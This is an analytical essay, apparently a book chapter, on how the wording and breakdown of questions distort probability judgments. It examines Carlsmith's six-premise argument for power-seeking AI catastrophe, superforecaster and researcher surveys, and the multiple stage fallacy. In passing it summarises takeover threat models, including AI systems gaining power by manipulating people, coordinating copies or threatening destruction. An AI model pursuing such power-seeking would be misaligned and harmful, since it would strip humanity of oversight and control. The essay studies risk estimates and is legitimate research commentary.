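Collins and colleagues tested whether coherence can identify who is likely to be right. They reanalysed older experiments, none of which used experts. In one pair of experiments, 58 psychology students judged statements on 60 topics. For example, they gave the probability that Neil Armstrong was the first person on the moon, that Buzz Aldrin was, and that one or the other was. The first two probabilities should add up to the third, so this is a direct test of additivity.

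When Collins and colleagues gave more weight to students whose answers on a topic obeyed this rule, the group's average error fell by up to 21.4% compared with an unweighted average. In experiments where 2,858 people had to infer the species of turtles from genetic evidence, the reduction reached 38.0%. The turtle problems could be solved with Bayes' theorem, so a person who followed the rules of probability would arrive at the right answer.

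The moon questions need another explanation, because knowing the rules of probability does not reveal who walked on the moon. Collins and colleagues suggest that coherence on these questions is a by-product of knowledge. Someone who knows that it was Armstrong will answer 100%, 0% and 100% without thinking about additivity. The weighting worked better when the related questions were far apart, because students who were guessing could no longer make their answers consistent by remembering earlier ones.

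A coherent person can still be wrong. A student certain that it was Aldrin answers 0%, 100% and 100%, which add up. In the turtle experiments, four participants answered 50% to everything and received extra weight because their numbers happened to fit together. Coherence on other topics was also a poor guide to accuracy. Weighting students by it improved accuracy only slightly, and only when the related questions were far apart. In the tribe experiment, giving more weight to the more coherent analysts was no better than a plain average.

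Knowledge should produce even less coherence as a by-product when people judge uncertain future events. No one knows the outcome of an election five years away the way people know who walked on the moon, so forecasters can seldom be coherent just by knowing the answer. Collins and colleagues nevertheless expect both explanations to apply to forecasting, which requires knowledge of the world and skill in combining it.

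In *Measuring probabilistic coherence to identify superior forecasters*, Ho, Budescu and Himmelstein (2025) developed the Coherence Forecasting Scale, a questionnaire on the rules of probability. In three tournaments with prizes for accuracy, people with higher scores made better forecasts, and the scale predicted accuracy better than any other personal or demographic measure in the study.

An earlier presentation of the scale by Ho and Budescu (2020) comes closest to testing subadditivity in practised forecasters, because some of its questions ask about three possible outcomes. The 243 members of the public forecasting site Good Judgment Open who took it scored an average of 0.88, and those with higher scores had smaller forecasting errors (a correlation of −0.41). But the average also covers questions about pairs of outcomes, time horizons, distances and ranges, so we can't tell from it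 how often the answers about three outcomes were incoherent, or whether they added up to too much or too little. The questionnaire also measures how people answer when a rule is obviously the subject of the question, whereas Tetlock's foxes made their errors while thinking about Canada.

Other new tests include coherence in a general measure of skill. Merkle, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests*, combined the scale with tests of number skills, pattern recognition and reasoning to give each person a single score. They say the assumption that one number can describe a forecaster is surely incorrect, but they accept it because they aim to predict accuracy. A high score on such a test is therefore weak evidence about any particular bias.

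*The Forecasting Proficiency Test* (2025) takes an hour and accounts for 75% of the differences in forecasters' accuracy. Bayesian reasoning and sensitivity to base rates predicted accuracy even after the researchers controlled for general intelligence. Two thirds of the superforecasters who took the test scored above the 75th percentile. A participant in the Good Judgment Project notes in Telling the Future's *the forecasting proficiency test* that an earlier version was better at identifying the worst forecasters than the best. These tests may not measure what sets superforecasters apart from competent forecasters.

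## Superforecasters estimating six premises of an argument for AI catastrophe

In September 2022, 21 superforecasters judged how likely each step is in a six-step argument that AI systems will permanently take power from humanity by 2070. The argument comes from *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) by Joe Carlsmith, then a research analyst at the foundation Open Philanthropy. Unlike the questions in most tests of coherence, the ones the superforecasters considered have no known answers yet.

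He uses the philosopher Toby Ord's definition of an existential catastrophe, which is the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Extinction would do this, but so could a permanent loss of control over the future. He focuses on AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or persuasion. These systems also make plans, using a model of the world accurate enough to represent what they would gain from power over people. He calls them APS systems (advanced, planning and strategically aware). Power helps with almost any objective, so he worries that a system with a badly chosen objective would try to gain power and stop people from taking it back.

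Carlsmith splits the argument for AI catastrophe into a chain of premises. Each premise is given a probability that assumes the earlier ones are true, and these probabilities are multiplied together.

| Premise | What has to be true by 2070 | Carlsmith's probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | Building APS systems is possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives | There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
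| Alignment difficulty | Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| High-impact failures | Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| Disempowerment | This power-seeking permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
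| Catastrophe | That loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5% and said he would add a point or two for scenarios that do not fit all six premises. By May 2022 he had raised his estimate to more than 10%. He said his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. When he tried low and high values for every premise, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

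### Adding causes and multiplying steps

Support theory clearly predicts that people tend to overestimate the probability of each cause on a list, and so the sum of those probabilities. In a chain of premises, however, the only alternative to each step is that it fails. A forecaster may picture the step more vividly than its failure, or the reverse, and the theory does not predict which.

Suppose that the evidence for each of six steps is exactly as strong as the evidence against it, and that a vague description keeps only 60% of the support a detailed one would earn. Dividing the support for the step by the support for both sides gives these results:

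| How the forecaster pictures each step | Support for the step and for its failure | Probability of each step | Product of six steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides in equal detail | 1 and 1 | 50% | 1.6% |
| The step vividly, its failure packed | 1 and 0.6 | 62.5% | 6.0% |
| The ways to fail listed, the step packed | 0.6 and 1 | 37.5% | 0.3% |

The answers in the lower two rows are only 12.5 points from 50%, which is small for judgments this uncertain. But the resulting estimates of catastrophe differ by a factor of more than 20, because multiplying the six premises' probabilities compounds the same small error six times.

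The forecaster could not spot the error from the numbers, because the probability that a step in the chain holds and the probability that it fails add up to 100% in all three rows, as binary complementarity requires. By contrast, a doctor whose probabilities for the possible diagnoses add up to 137% can see that something has gone wrong.

Reversing the question is a weak check on the effects of wording. Carlsmith suspected that people find it more respectable to be sceptical of a claim, whatever the claim is, so he also wrote a version in which each step is a reason why humanity would be safe. It gave a 95% chance of avoiding this kind of catastrophe, which matches his original 5% chance of one. But he had chosen the numbers to agree, and he doubted that the exercise did much to remove those effects.

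His text gives reasons for and against most steps. On disempowerment, he lists ways AI systems might gain power, including paying or manipulating people, developing new technology, coordinating among copies of themselves and threatening destruction. He also lists ways people might respond to early failures, including recalling products, passing laws, signing international agreements and banning some systems worldwide. Readers' estimates will be closer to the middle row of the table if they remember the first list better, and closer to the bottom row if they remember the second better.

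Measuring the effect of the wording would require giving randomly chosen groups of forecasters different descriptions of the same premises, as Redelmeier and colleagues did with the lists of diagnoses at Stanford. The superforecasters all answered the same survey, so we can't separate the effect of the wording from their opinions about AI.

### What the superforecasters answered

Open Philanthropy recommended a $231,000 contract with the company Good Judgment for the review. The 21 superforecasters, ten of whom counted as experts on AI, first worked alone. Good Judgment then put the questions on a platform where they could challenge one another, and more superforecasters added their own forecasts. A last round of changes took place in May 2023. The superforecasters' figures in this table are medians, except the product.

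| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters working alone, 2022 | Superforecasters, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
| Product of the six numbers | 5.1% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Stated total | 5% | 0.3% | 1% |

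The superforecasters thought it more likely than Carlsmith did that people would be able to build these systems, would want to, and would find safe ones much harder to make than dangerous ones that look attractive. Their medians for these three premises multiply to 42%, twice his 21%. They were more sceptical about what would happen once the systems were in use. Carlsmith thought that if the systems caused $1 trillion of damage, humanity would have a 40% chance of losing control for good, while the superforecasters' median was 5%, an eighth of his estimate.

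The superforecasters' final total of 1% is about five times the product of their medians for the six premises. This gap doesn't show that going step by step lowered their estimate, or that they thought catastrophe likelier when they considered it as a whole, because the product of medians need not equal the median of the products. Suppose three forecasters judge two premises. One says 20% and 80%, another says 80% and 20%, and the last says 20% for both. Their totals are 16%, 16% and 4%, so the median total is 16%. But the median for each premise is 20%, and the product of those medians is 4%.

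The 2022 forecasts show that the comparison is unreliable. In that round, the product of the medians was 0.9% and the median total was 0.3%, so the total was lower than the product, the opposite of the later result. A real tendency to think the whole likelier than its steps imply should not reverse between two rounds of the same project. The group had also changed, since more people joined after the first round, and the final median used each person's last forecast. Between the rounds, the medians for the last three premises all fell, yet the median total tripled.

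Good Judgment also asked the superforecasters directly for the probability of catastrophe by 2200, assuming that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists by 2070. Their median was 6% that humanity would go extinct, or lose much of its future potential, because it had lost control of AGI. This figure is not directly comparable with the 1%, because it covers another 130 years and assumes that AGI exists, whereas the 1% also includes the possibility that nobody builds dangerous systems in time.

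The definitions of AGI and APS systems also differ. The superforecasters gave a 40% chance that AGI would exist by 2070 but an 80% chance that APS systems would be feasible by then, so they presumably regarded AGI as harder to build. Multiplying 40% by 6% gives a 2.4% chance that AGI arrives by 2070 and leads to catastrophe by 2200. A person could believe this and give 1% to the six-premise version by 2070 without contradiction.

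The last premise is hard to treat as a forecast, because whether a permanent loss of power would be an existential catastrophe depends partly on ethical judgments about how good a future run by AI systems would be. The superforecasters' individual answers in 2022 ranged from 0.1% to 100%, and Carlsmith cited the ethical nature of the question as a reason not to defer to their median. Without that premise, the superforecasters' medians imply a 0.5% chance of disempowerment and Carlsmith's numbers imply 5.4%, which shrinks the gap from a factor of about 25 to about 10.

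Even the word "disempowerment" can be read in different ways. Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions*, sent to an earlier group of reviewers, warned that the claims lacked precise definitions. One reviewer replied that he had trouble picturing what would count as disempowerment. He could see a case for answering either yes or no if software copies of human minds ran the world. A forecaster who thinks only of extinction or enslavement would reasonably give a lower probability than one who includes a gradual, peaceful loss of influence. Support theory is about different descriptions of the same event, but people here may have been judging different events.

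### Totals that were already products

According to *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, the superforecasters' survey included a question that the earlier reviewers had not seen. After explaining the concern that a series of premises may bias people towards low numbers, it asked forecasters whether the product of their six probabilities differed significantly from the probability they would have given the whole argument directly, and in which direction.

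The individual forecasts from 2022 indicate how much difference there could have been. Seventeen of the 21 superforecasters gave six usable probabilities and a total. (One of the others answered every question twice, under two definitions, and three gave a total or a premise only in words or left one out.) For 13 of the 17, the stated total matches the product of that person's own six numbers, allowing for rounding. The other four were:

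| Superforecaster | Product of the six premises | Stated total |
|---|---|---|
| An AI expert | 0.007% | 5% |
| Another AI expert | 0.4% | 15% |
| A non-expert | 2.8% | 5% |
| Another non-expert | 16% | 12% |

Most of the superforecasters had evidently multiplied their probabilities, unlike nearly all of the doctors in the survey by Arkes and colleagues. But an overall probability calculated from the premises is no evidence of what a forecaster would have estimated without them.

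The two largest gaps probably arose because the experts misunderstood the question. The first expert in the table gave 7% for high-impact failures, 5% for disempowerment and 6% for catastrophe, then stated a total of 5%. These look like estimates of how likely the world is to reach each step, but the survey asked for the probability of each step if all the earlier ones have happened. The second expert gave 40%, 15% and 10% for the same premises and a total of 15%, which fits the same reading. Multiplying such numbers counts the same doubts several times, so the product is far too low.

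The remaining two forecasters' totals differ from their products for some other reason. One total is higher and the other lower, both by less than a factor of two.

### The multiple stage fallacy

The concern in Good Judgment's extra question goes back to a forecast about Donald Trump. In August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination for president, gave each a probability of 50%, and multiplied them to get about 2%. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher who has long warned that advanced AI could destroy humanity, used this forecast in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* to illustrate a general mistake.

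By the time Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed four of the six stages. Silver's estimates implied a 25% chance that Trump would pass the remaining two, but prediction markets put it at 74%. Yudkowsky identified three errors that such estimates tend to contain. People forget to assume that the earlier stages have happened when they estimate a later one. They overlook other routes to the same outcome. They also avoid probabilities near 0% or 100%, so anyone can make an event look unlikely by dividing it into enough stages.

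Six steps at 90% each give a combined probability of 53%, and six at 80% give 26%. A person who believes catastrophe is more likely than not, and who accepts all six of Carlsmith's premises as necessary, has to give them an average probability of about 90%. Yudkowsky noted that probabilities this high sound overconfident, especially to people who have read a lot about the dangers of overconfidence.

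Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, applied the objection to Carlsmith in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. He argued that trying to look reasonably uncertain pushes the probability of an n-step argument towards 1 in 2^n, which is about 1.5% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% is between these, and Soares worried that the argument's format had influenced it more than the evidence had.

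Soares also ran a small test of the effect on himself. Carlsmith had compressed the argument into three premises in an appendix, and Soares quickly gave them 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. He then went through the original six premises and got 69%. He had predicted that the longer chain would give a lower number, but he was looking for the effect and chose his numbers off the cuff. The difference was eight points, while he and Carlsmith disagreed by more than 70, so most of their disagreement was about AI rather than the format of the argument.

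People still raise this objection. *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* criticises a blogger who split the case for AI doom into five stages, and points out that even 90% per stage gives only 59% overall. Any five events that must all happen give the same result at 90% each, including five that really are uncertain. To show that the blogger made a mistake, a critic has to show that particular stages deserve higher probabilities or that the outcome does not need all of them.

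### What the replies establish

Jeff Kaufman had estimated the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) would work by listing many things that could go wrong. Yudkowsky called this estimate an egregious example of the fallacy. Kaufman replied that each of his probabilities assumed the earlier steps had gone well, and that he had left out alternative routes because he thought one route was by far the most likely. He also said he had not set out to reach a low number. Friends had nearly persuaded him that cryonics would work, and writing down the steps changed his mind. He wanted to see more cases before anyone called the method a fallacy.

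His last point is a good one, because the main example is a single election, and people tend to remember a striking failure better than the many unlikely events that did not happen. *Multiple stage fallacy* allows that Silver's low estimate may have been reasonable in August 2015, when many people underrated Trump. It identifies the more likely error as his implied claim that, if Trump passed four stages, he would still have at best an even chance at each of the others.

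Carlsmith acknowledged in his report that the number of premises could affect the verdict, but noted that a short argument or a direct estimate can hide how many things have to go wrong. Finding a bias in one method does not make another more reliable. The conjunction fallacies that Arkes and colleagues found among doctors support his point, since a direct estimate that exceeds the product of the premises' probabilities may itself be wrong.

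In his replies to Soares, he added that some arguments do need many things to happen. For example, the chance of winning the lottery and, shortly afterwards, being struck by lightning while a shark eats you should be tiny, and splitting it into parts is the right way to see that. A good breakdown has exactly as many steps as the argument needs. He thought three was about the minimum for the argument about AI.

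### Testing the three errors on the six premises

Yudkowsky's three errors would distort the AI estimates differently, and the published numbers make it possible to estimate how much each might matter.

Avoiding extreme numbers has surprisingly little effect on Carlsmith's total. Suppose each of his first five answers is a weighted average, with two fifths of the weight on 50% and the rest on the number he would give without any pull towards the middle. This is the same kind of adjustment as the pull towards equal shares in the prediction markets. Removing the pull changes his answers from 65%, 80%, 40%, 65% and 40% to 75%, 100%, 33%, 75% and 33%. With his 95% for the last premise, the total rises from 5.1% to 5.9%. The correction raises the answers above 50% and lowers the two below 50%, and these changes nearly cancel.

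The superforecasters' most important answer was their median of 5% for disempowerment. If they avoided extreme numbers, they would have reported a higher probability than they believed, and the product of the six probabilities would have been too high. Soares's calculation assumes that each premise deserves a probability near 100%, which Carlsmith and the superforecasters dispute.

Failing to assume that the earlier steps have happened could matter much more. A forecaster might think society is equally likely to handle AI well or badly, and that each of three later premises has a 20% chance of holding if it does well and an 80% chance if it does badly. The forecaster's overall probability for each premise is then 50%, and multiplying the three gives 12.5%.

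The correct answer is 26%, the average of 0.8³ and 0.2³. If the first premise holds, society is probably handling AI badly, so the probability of the second should rise to 68%, and if that holds too, the probability of the third should rise to about 76%. The forecaster has to imagine being surprised that a premise held, then reason as if it really had. Yudkowsky suggests that people update much less fully on an imagined event than on a real one.

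Carlsmith partly accepted this criticism. Soares argued that an AI system able to cause $1 trillion of damage would probably be able to kill everyone, so few systems could do the first but not the second. Carlsmith replied that he had been considering changing his estimate for disempowerment to reflect a stronger link between the two outcomes. With his other estimates unchanged, the figure for disempowerment would have had to rise from 40% to about 78% to bring his overall estimate to 10%.

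The superforecasters' median of 5% for the same premise could mean that they saw a wide gap between the two outcomes, or that some of them did not fully imagine a world in which AI systems had already done that much harm.

Carlsmith allowed for the last error, overlooking other routes to catastrophe, by calling his estimate a lower bound. A catastrophe could occur without all six premises if, for instance, developers released a dangerous system by accident or built one out of scientific curiosity without strong incentives. But he doubted that such cases made up anything close to half of the risk. If he is right, including them would raise the estimate from 5% to less than 10%.

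### Breaking survival into steps

Soares objected that Carlsmith's positively worded version had not solved the problem. In that version, humanity is safe if any one of the six premises fails, so middling answers push the probability of safety towards 63 in 64. Soares wanted to see a chain in which survival requires several things at once. In an example that was not his own forecast, he supposed that humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a competent research culture. Probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% would then give a 22.5% chance of surviving until 2070.

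Someone who accepted both Carlsmith's numbers for catastrophe and Soares's illustrative numbers for survival would give catastrophe 5% and survival 22.5%. These add up to only 27.5%, although the two outcomes cover nearly every possibility, which is the opposite of subadditivity. The total is too low because each chain requires several things to go one way and leaves out other routes to its conclusion. Carlsmith made this point about the survival chain, noting that humanity might well survive with less than 20 years to prepare.

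The forecaster Eli Lifland raised a related concern in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. He thought Carlsmith's premises encouraged people to consider one system or set of systems and lose sight of how many developers there might be. He compared humanity's situation to a strategy board game, in which players aim for positions from which they can expect to win. Humanity has to reach a situation in which nobody, anywhere, deploys a system that takes control, and one harmless AI system does not ensure that.

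In support theory's terms, the word "some" in "some deployed systems" packs many possibilities into one premise. If 20 developers each have an independent 5% chance of deploying a system that seeks power on a damaging scale, the probability that at least one does so is 64%. A reader who pictures a single careful developer could easily give a much lower estimate, as in the row of the earlier table where the premise is packed and its failures are not.

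*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage fallacy* describes a risk of this remedy. If people give each route a moderate probability because it feels reasonable, dividing an event into enough alternative routes can make it look almost certain, just as dividing it into enough necessary stages can make it look almost impossible. Ten independent routes to catastrophe at 10% each give a total probability of 65%. Someone who lists 20 developers and gives each 5% may be making this mistake, especially if the developers would all learn from the first serious accident.

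Lifland's own answers to the six premises were 65%, 90%, 75%, 90%, 80% and 95%, which multiply to about 30%. He reached this high number even though he complained that the chain of premises biases people towards low ones. He put the probability of any existential catastrophe brought about by AI, including routes outside the premises, at 35% to 40%. He and the superforecasters differed most on disempowerment, where he gave 80% and their final median was 5%.

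Lifland also helped to start Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with strong track records, some of them superforecasters. Its members discussed Carlsmith's report section by section over several weeks. Nearly all of them gave at least a 5% chance that power-seeking AI would disempower humanity by 2070, whereas multiplying the median estimates of Good Judgment's superforecasters gives about 0.5% for the same outcome. In a later survey, 11 members directly estimated the probability of AI takeover by 2100. Their answers ranged from 3% to 91.5%, with a combined estimate of 25%.

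Samotsvety's members estimated the probability of AI takeover in a single question, while Good Judgment's superforecasters estimated six premises, which may explain part of the difference. But the groups' membership also differed. Samotsvety had recruited partly through social connections, and several members were already deeply involved in effective altruism, a movement in which concern about AI catastrophe is common. Among the five who had not been deeply involved before joining, the estimate for 2100 was 14%.

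## AI researchers and forecasters estimating catastrophe by cause

Support theory predicts that people who judge each possible cause of an AI catastrophe separately will give the causes a higher total probability than other people give to AI catastrophe as a whole. Two large projects allow a partial test. The research group AI Impacts has repeatedly surveyed AI researchers about human extinction, giving different wordings to different people. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which superforecasters and experts estimated the risk from several threats to humanity and the total risk. The AI researchers gave one part a higher probability than the whole, while the forecasters' estimates for the parts added up to less than the whole.

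### Three wordings of one question

Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys, added two questions about extinction in 2022 because an older question about "extremely bad" outcomes left it unclear what respondents had in mind. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a much larger survey, from autumn 2023, of 2,778 researchers who had recently published at six leading AI conferences and journals. It included the same two questions and a third, and each respondent saw only one of the three, chosen at random.

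All three questions ask for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In the general question, the cause is future AI advances. In the loss-of-control question, it is human inability to control future advanced AI systems. The 100-year question is the general question with a time limit.

| Question | 2022: respondents, mean, median | 2023: respondents, mean, median |
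|---|---|---|
| General | 149, 15.7%, 5% | 1,321, 16.2%, 5% |
| Loss of control | 162, 20.5%, 10% | 661, 19.4%, 10% |
| General, within 100 years | not asked | 655, 14.4%, 5% |

AI advances could lead to extinction through loss of control or in other ways, such as a terrorist group using AI to engineer a virus. The estimates for loss of control should therefore be no higher than those for AI advances in general, but in both years the mean was higher and the median was twice as high.

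Grace found this odd and suggested in AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* that it might have happened because different people answered the two questions and the median lay near the divide between 5% and 10%. The 2022 groups were small enough for this to be plausible. Judging by the published means and standard deviations, chance alone would produce a gap as large as that year's 4.8 points about 8% of the time. The 2023 gap was 3.2 points, but the groups were much larger, so chance would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time.

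Grace's point about the medians still holds. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when a few people change their answers. In 2023, the share of respondents who gave at least 10% ranged from 41% to 51% across the three questions. The means differ by about a fifth, which describes the effect better than the doubling of the median.

The 100-year question produced a slightly lower mean than the general one, as it should, though the difference is small enough to be due to chance. A time limit rules out some possibilities without bringing any particular cause to mind. The phrase "human inability to control" names a mechanism, which support theory predicts will make the outcome seem more likely.

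### Why a part above its whole is the stronger anomaly

A forecaster's probabilities for separate causes of catastrophe can add up to more than the probability for catastrophe overall without contradiction, because the causes can overlap. If an AI system started a nuclear war that ended humanity, the event would count as both an AI catastrophe and a nuclear one. Overlap cannot explain rating one cause as more likely than catastrophe from any cause, and that comparison does not require a complete list of causes.

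The comparison also works with medians, even though the medians for separate causes do not generally add up to the median for the total. If every researcher would give the general question at least as high a probability as the loss-of-control question, the median for the general question would be at least as high. So if the loss-of-control median is higher, and the two groups differ only in which question they saw, at least some researchers hold contradictory probabilities.

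Support theory allows a vague whole to receive less support than one vivid part, because it limits how much support a packed description can have but sets no minimum. The 2023 means give a rough idea of how much support the vague wording lost. If we treat them as one person's answers, and assume that the case for humanity's survival seemed equally strong under both wordings, the general description had about 80% as much support as loss of control alone. Because the general description also covers other causes, it kept at most about 80% of the support that all of its parts would have received. That upper limit is within the range found for the Oscar nominees.

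The researchers may also have been answering different questions. The loss-of-control question asks about human inability to control AI "causing" extinction, so a respondent could assume the inability and estimate only the chance that extinction would follow. Someone who reads it that way should give a higher number. AI Impacts tests its questions by having people think aloud as they answer, which makes widespread misreading less likely but can't rule it out.

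AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which Grace published in October 2025, defends the survey by comparing specific risks with the general one. She argues that if people give at least 5% to extinction within 100 years, or to a more specific version of the problem, the whole group presumably gives at least 5% to extinction from AI at any time. The argument would be sound if the researchers' estimates were coherent. But the same reasoning applied to the loss-of-control question implies a median of at least 10% for the general risk, and the people asked about the general risk gave a median of 5%. A cautious reader can accept that the median researcher sees a risk of at least 5% while doubting that any one wording measures it precisely.

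In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the machine-learning researcher Tim van Erven objected that the survey asked about extinction without specifying a mechanism, and he regretted taking part. Grace replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern. Naming a mechanism would make the question clearer, but the loss-of-control results suggest that it could also lead to higher estimates.

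### Other effects of description on the same researchers

Nearly all respondents also answered the older question. They assumed that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and divided 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad (for example, human extinction).

The older question has a category that includes extinction and assumes that very capable AI exists, so its answers should be higher than those to the general extinction question. In 2023, however, the mean for that category was 9%, compared with 16.2% for extinction or disempowerment on the general question. Support theory offers an explanation: the general question groups all other futures together, while the older one lists four alternatives and requires respondents to assign a probability to each. The longer list of diagnoses at Stanford lowered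 the judged probability of gastroenteritis in the same way.

But in 2022 the older question had a mean of 14%, close to the 15.7% for the general extinction question. The wording was the same in both years, so a stable effect of the list should have produced similar gaps. Some of the 2023 gap probably has another cause.

Forecasts of dates were much more inconsistent. Grace and colleagues asked one group when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than humans, and another when machines would be able to do every occupation. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. These dates should be close, because an occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks.

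The group that forecast the full automation of occupations had first considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and named a job likely to be among the last automated. Grace and colleagues mention that considering these examples may have shifted the forecasts. If so, listing examples made the event seem more remote, because full automation requires every occupation on the list to be automated, while extinction requires only one of its possible causes. They also mention other explanations, such as different assumptions about disruption to science, and do not claim to know which is right.

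### Four causes and a total

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the same people estimated both the total risk of catastrophe and the risk from individual causes. According to Williams, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, the 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, some of whom specialised in particular threats such as AI or pandemics. From June to October 2022 they made forecasts alone, then in teams, and tried to persuade one another. The organisers could not wait until 2100 to reward accuracy, so for forecasts about distant dates they paid people partly for predicting other participants' answers.

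In the tournament, a catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction meant a population below 5,000. The organisers asked about pathogens in separate surveys because they feared that open discussion could spread dangerous ideas. The table gives medians for the period to 2100, mostly from Rose Hadshar's summary of the results.

| Cause | Superforecasters: catastrophe | Superforecasters: extinction | Specialists in each cause: extinction |
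|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear war | 4% | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Pathogens, natural and engineered | 1.8% | 0.012% | 1.01% |
| Other natural causes | 0.05% | 0.0043% | – |
| Sum of the causes | 8.0% | 0.47% | 4.6% |
| Total, judged directly | 9.05% | 1% | 6% |

The specialists' figure for nuclear war comes from a reader's comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The 6% is the median for the experts in general. Each figure in that column therefore comes from a different group, and only seven biorisk specialists answered the final survey.

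In all three columns, the causes add up to less than the total, which is the opposite of subadditivity. Correcting for overlap between causes would widen the gap, since a catastrophe in which an AI system used a pathogen would count twice. Hadshar notes that the organisers asked for the total as a separate question instead of calculating it from the causes.

### Why the medians can fall short

Coherent forecasters can produce this pattern. Suppose three people estimate the probability of catastrophe from AI, nuclear war and pathogens. Each gives 1% to a different cause and 0.1% to the other two, so each has a total of 1.2%. The median for every cause is 0.1%, and the three medians add up to 0.3%, a quarter of the median total.

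The example works because the three disagree about which threat is greatest. If the forecasters ranked in the same order on every threat, from least to most worried, the same person would give every median, and the medians would add up exactly as that person's own answers do. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that predictions were highly correlated across topics, so people who gave AI a high probability also tended to give high probabilities for pathogens and nuclear war. Medians should therefore explain less of the shortfall than the example suggests, although the correlation was not perfect.

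The total also includes causes the forecasters weren't asked about separately, such as technologies not yet invented. For the superforecasters' estimates to add up, these causes would have to account for about 0.53%, which is more than the superforecasters gave AI. That is surprisingly high, since people usually neglect possibilities that a question doesn't mention.

The shortfall is a larger share of the total over shorter periods. For extinction by 2050, the superforecasters' medians for AI, nuclear war and other natural causes add up to 0.04%, against a total of 0.3%. For 2030, the figures are 0.0015% and 0.01%. The organisers did not ask about pathogens for these dates, but the superforecasters put the risk from pathogens by 2100 at only 0.012%. That is far too little to account for the 2050 gap, and it could account for the 2030 gap only if most of the risk fell before 2030.

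The questions may also have prompted different kinds of thinking. According to Hadshar, many teams considered how hard it would be to kill nearly everyone. One team pointed out that about two million people live in the Sahara, and that uncontacted peoples alone may number ten thousand, twice the threshold for extinction. A forecaster who works through such obstacles for each cause can end up with estimates of thousandths of 1%. The question about total extinction does not specify a mechanism to check, so a small round number like 1% may seem low enough. This would fit Redden and Frederick's finding that detail can make an event seem less likely, especially when most of the detail is about obstacles. It would also explain why the shortfall is much smaller for catastrophes, which can happen without killing the last survivors.

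Teams also listed ways AI could kill huge numbers of people, including nanobots, bioweapons, nuclear weapons and attacks on supply chains. These lists are a form of unpacking, but the superforecasters' median for extinction from AI still ended at 0.38%, and few participants changed their minds during the tournament. Nobody gave the lists to a random half of the forecasters, so the tournament doesn't show what the estimates would have been without them.

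*Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* uses geometric means, which suit answers that differ by many factors of ten. On this measure, the annual risk of extinction from AI between 2023 and 2100 was about 40% of the total, close to the 38% that the superforecasters' medians imply. But geometric means don't settle the matter, because they don't add up either. When coherent people judge causes that do not overlap, the geometric mean of their totals is always at least as large as the sum of the geometric means for the causes. The proper test would add up each forecaster's own probabilities and compare the sum with that person's total. The institute has released the individual forecasts, so researchers can run this test.

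Unlike the AI researchers' estimates, the tournament medians are consistent. The median is lower for each cause than for the total, lower for extinction than for catastrophe, and lower for earlier deadlines than for later ones. Each forecaster answered all of these questions, and so could see that a part must not exceed its whole. The experts in Tetlock's scenario exercises on Canada also answered every question, and their probabilities still summed to far more than 100%. But they had to judge many branches of one scenario, while the tournament had only a few broad causes.

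### Pathways and formats

The overall estimates from experts on biological threats may also have been inconsistent with their estimates for particular routes to disaster. Williams reports that their median estimate for extinction from pathogens was 1.01%, more than 80 times the superforecasters' 0.012%. Yet the two groups gave fairly similar estimates for particular routes to a biological disaster, such as a laboratory leak or a state using a weapon. She suggests that one or both groups may not have connected their overall estimates with their estimates for these routes. The experts might also have had other routes in mind, such as an AI system releasing a pathogen.

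The questions about routes concerned much smaller events, some with a threshold of 1,000 deaths. Two people can agree on how often leaks happen but disagree about whether one could end humanity. The comparison therefore shows where the groups disagreed, but it does not prove that anyone's estimates were incoherent.

The format of the answer can matter far more than the list of causes. In a related study, the tournament's researchers asked college graduates to estimate existential risk. Some answered in percentages. Others saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". The second group's estimates were nearly six orders of magnitude lower, a far larger gap than any excess found among doctors or analysts.

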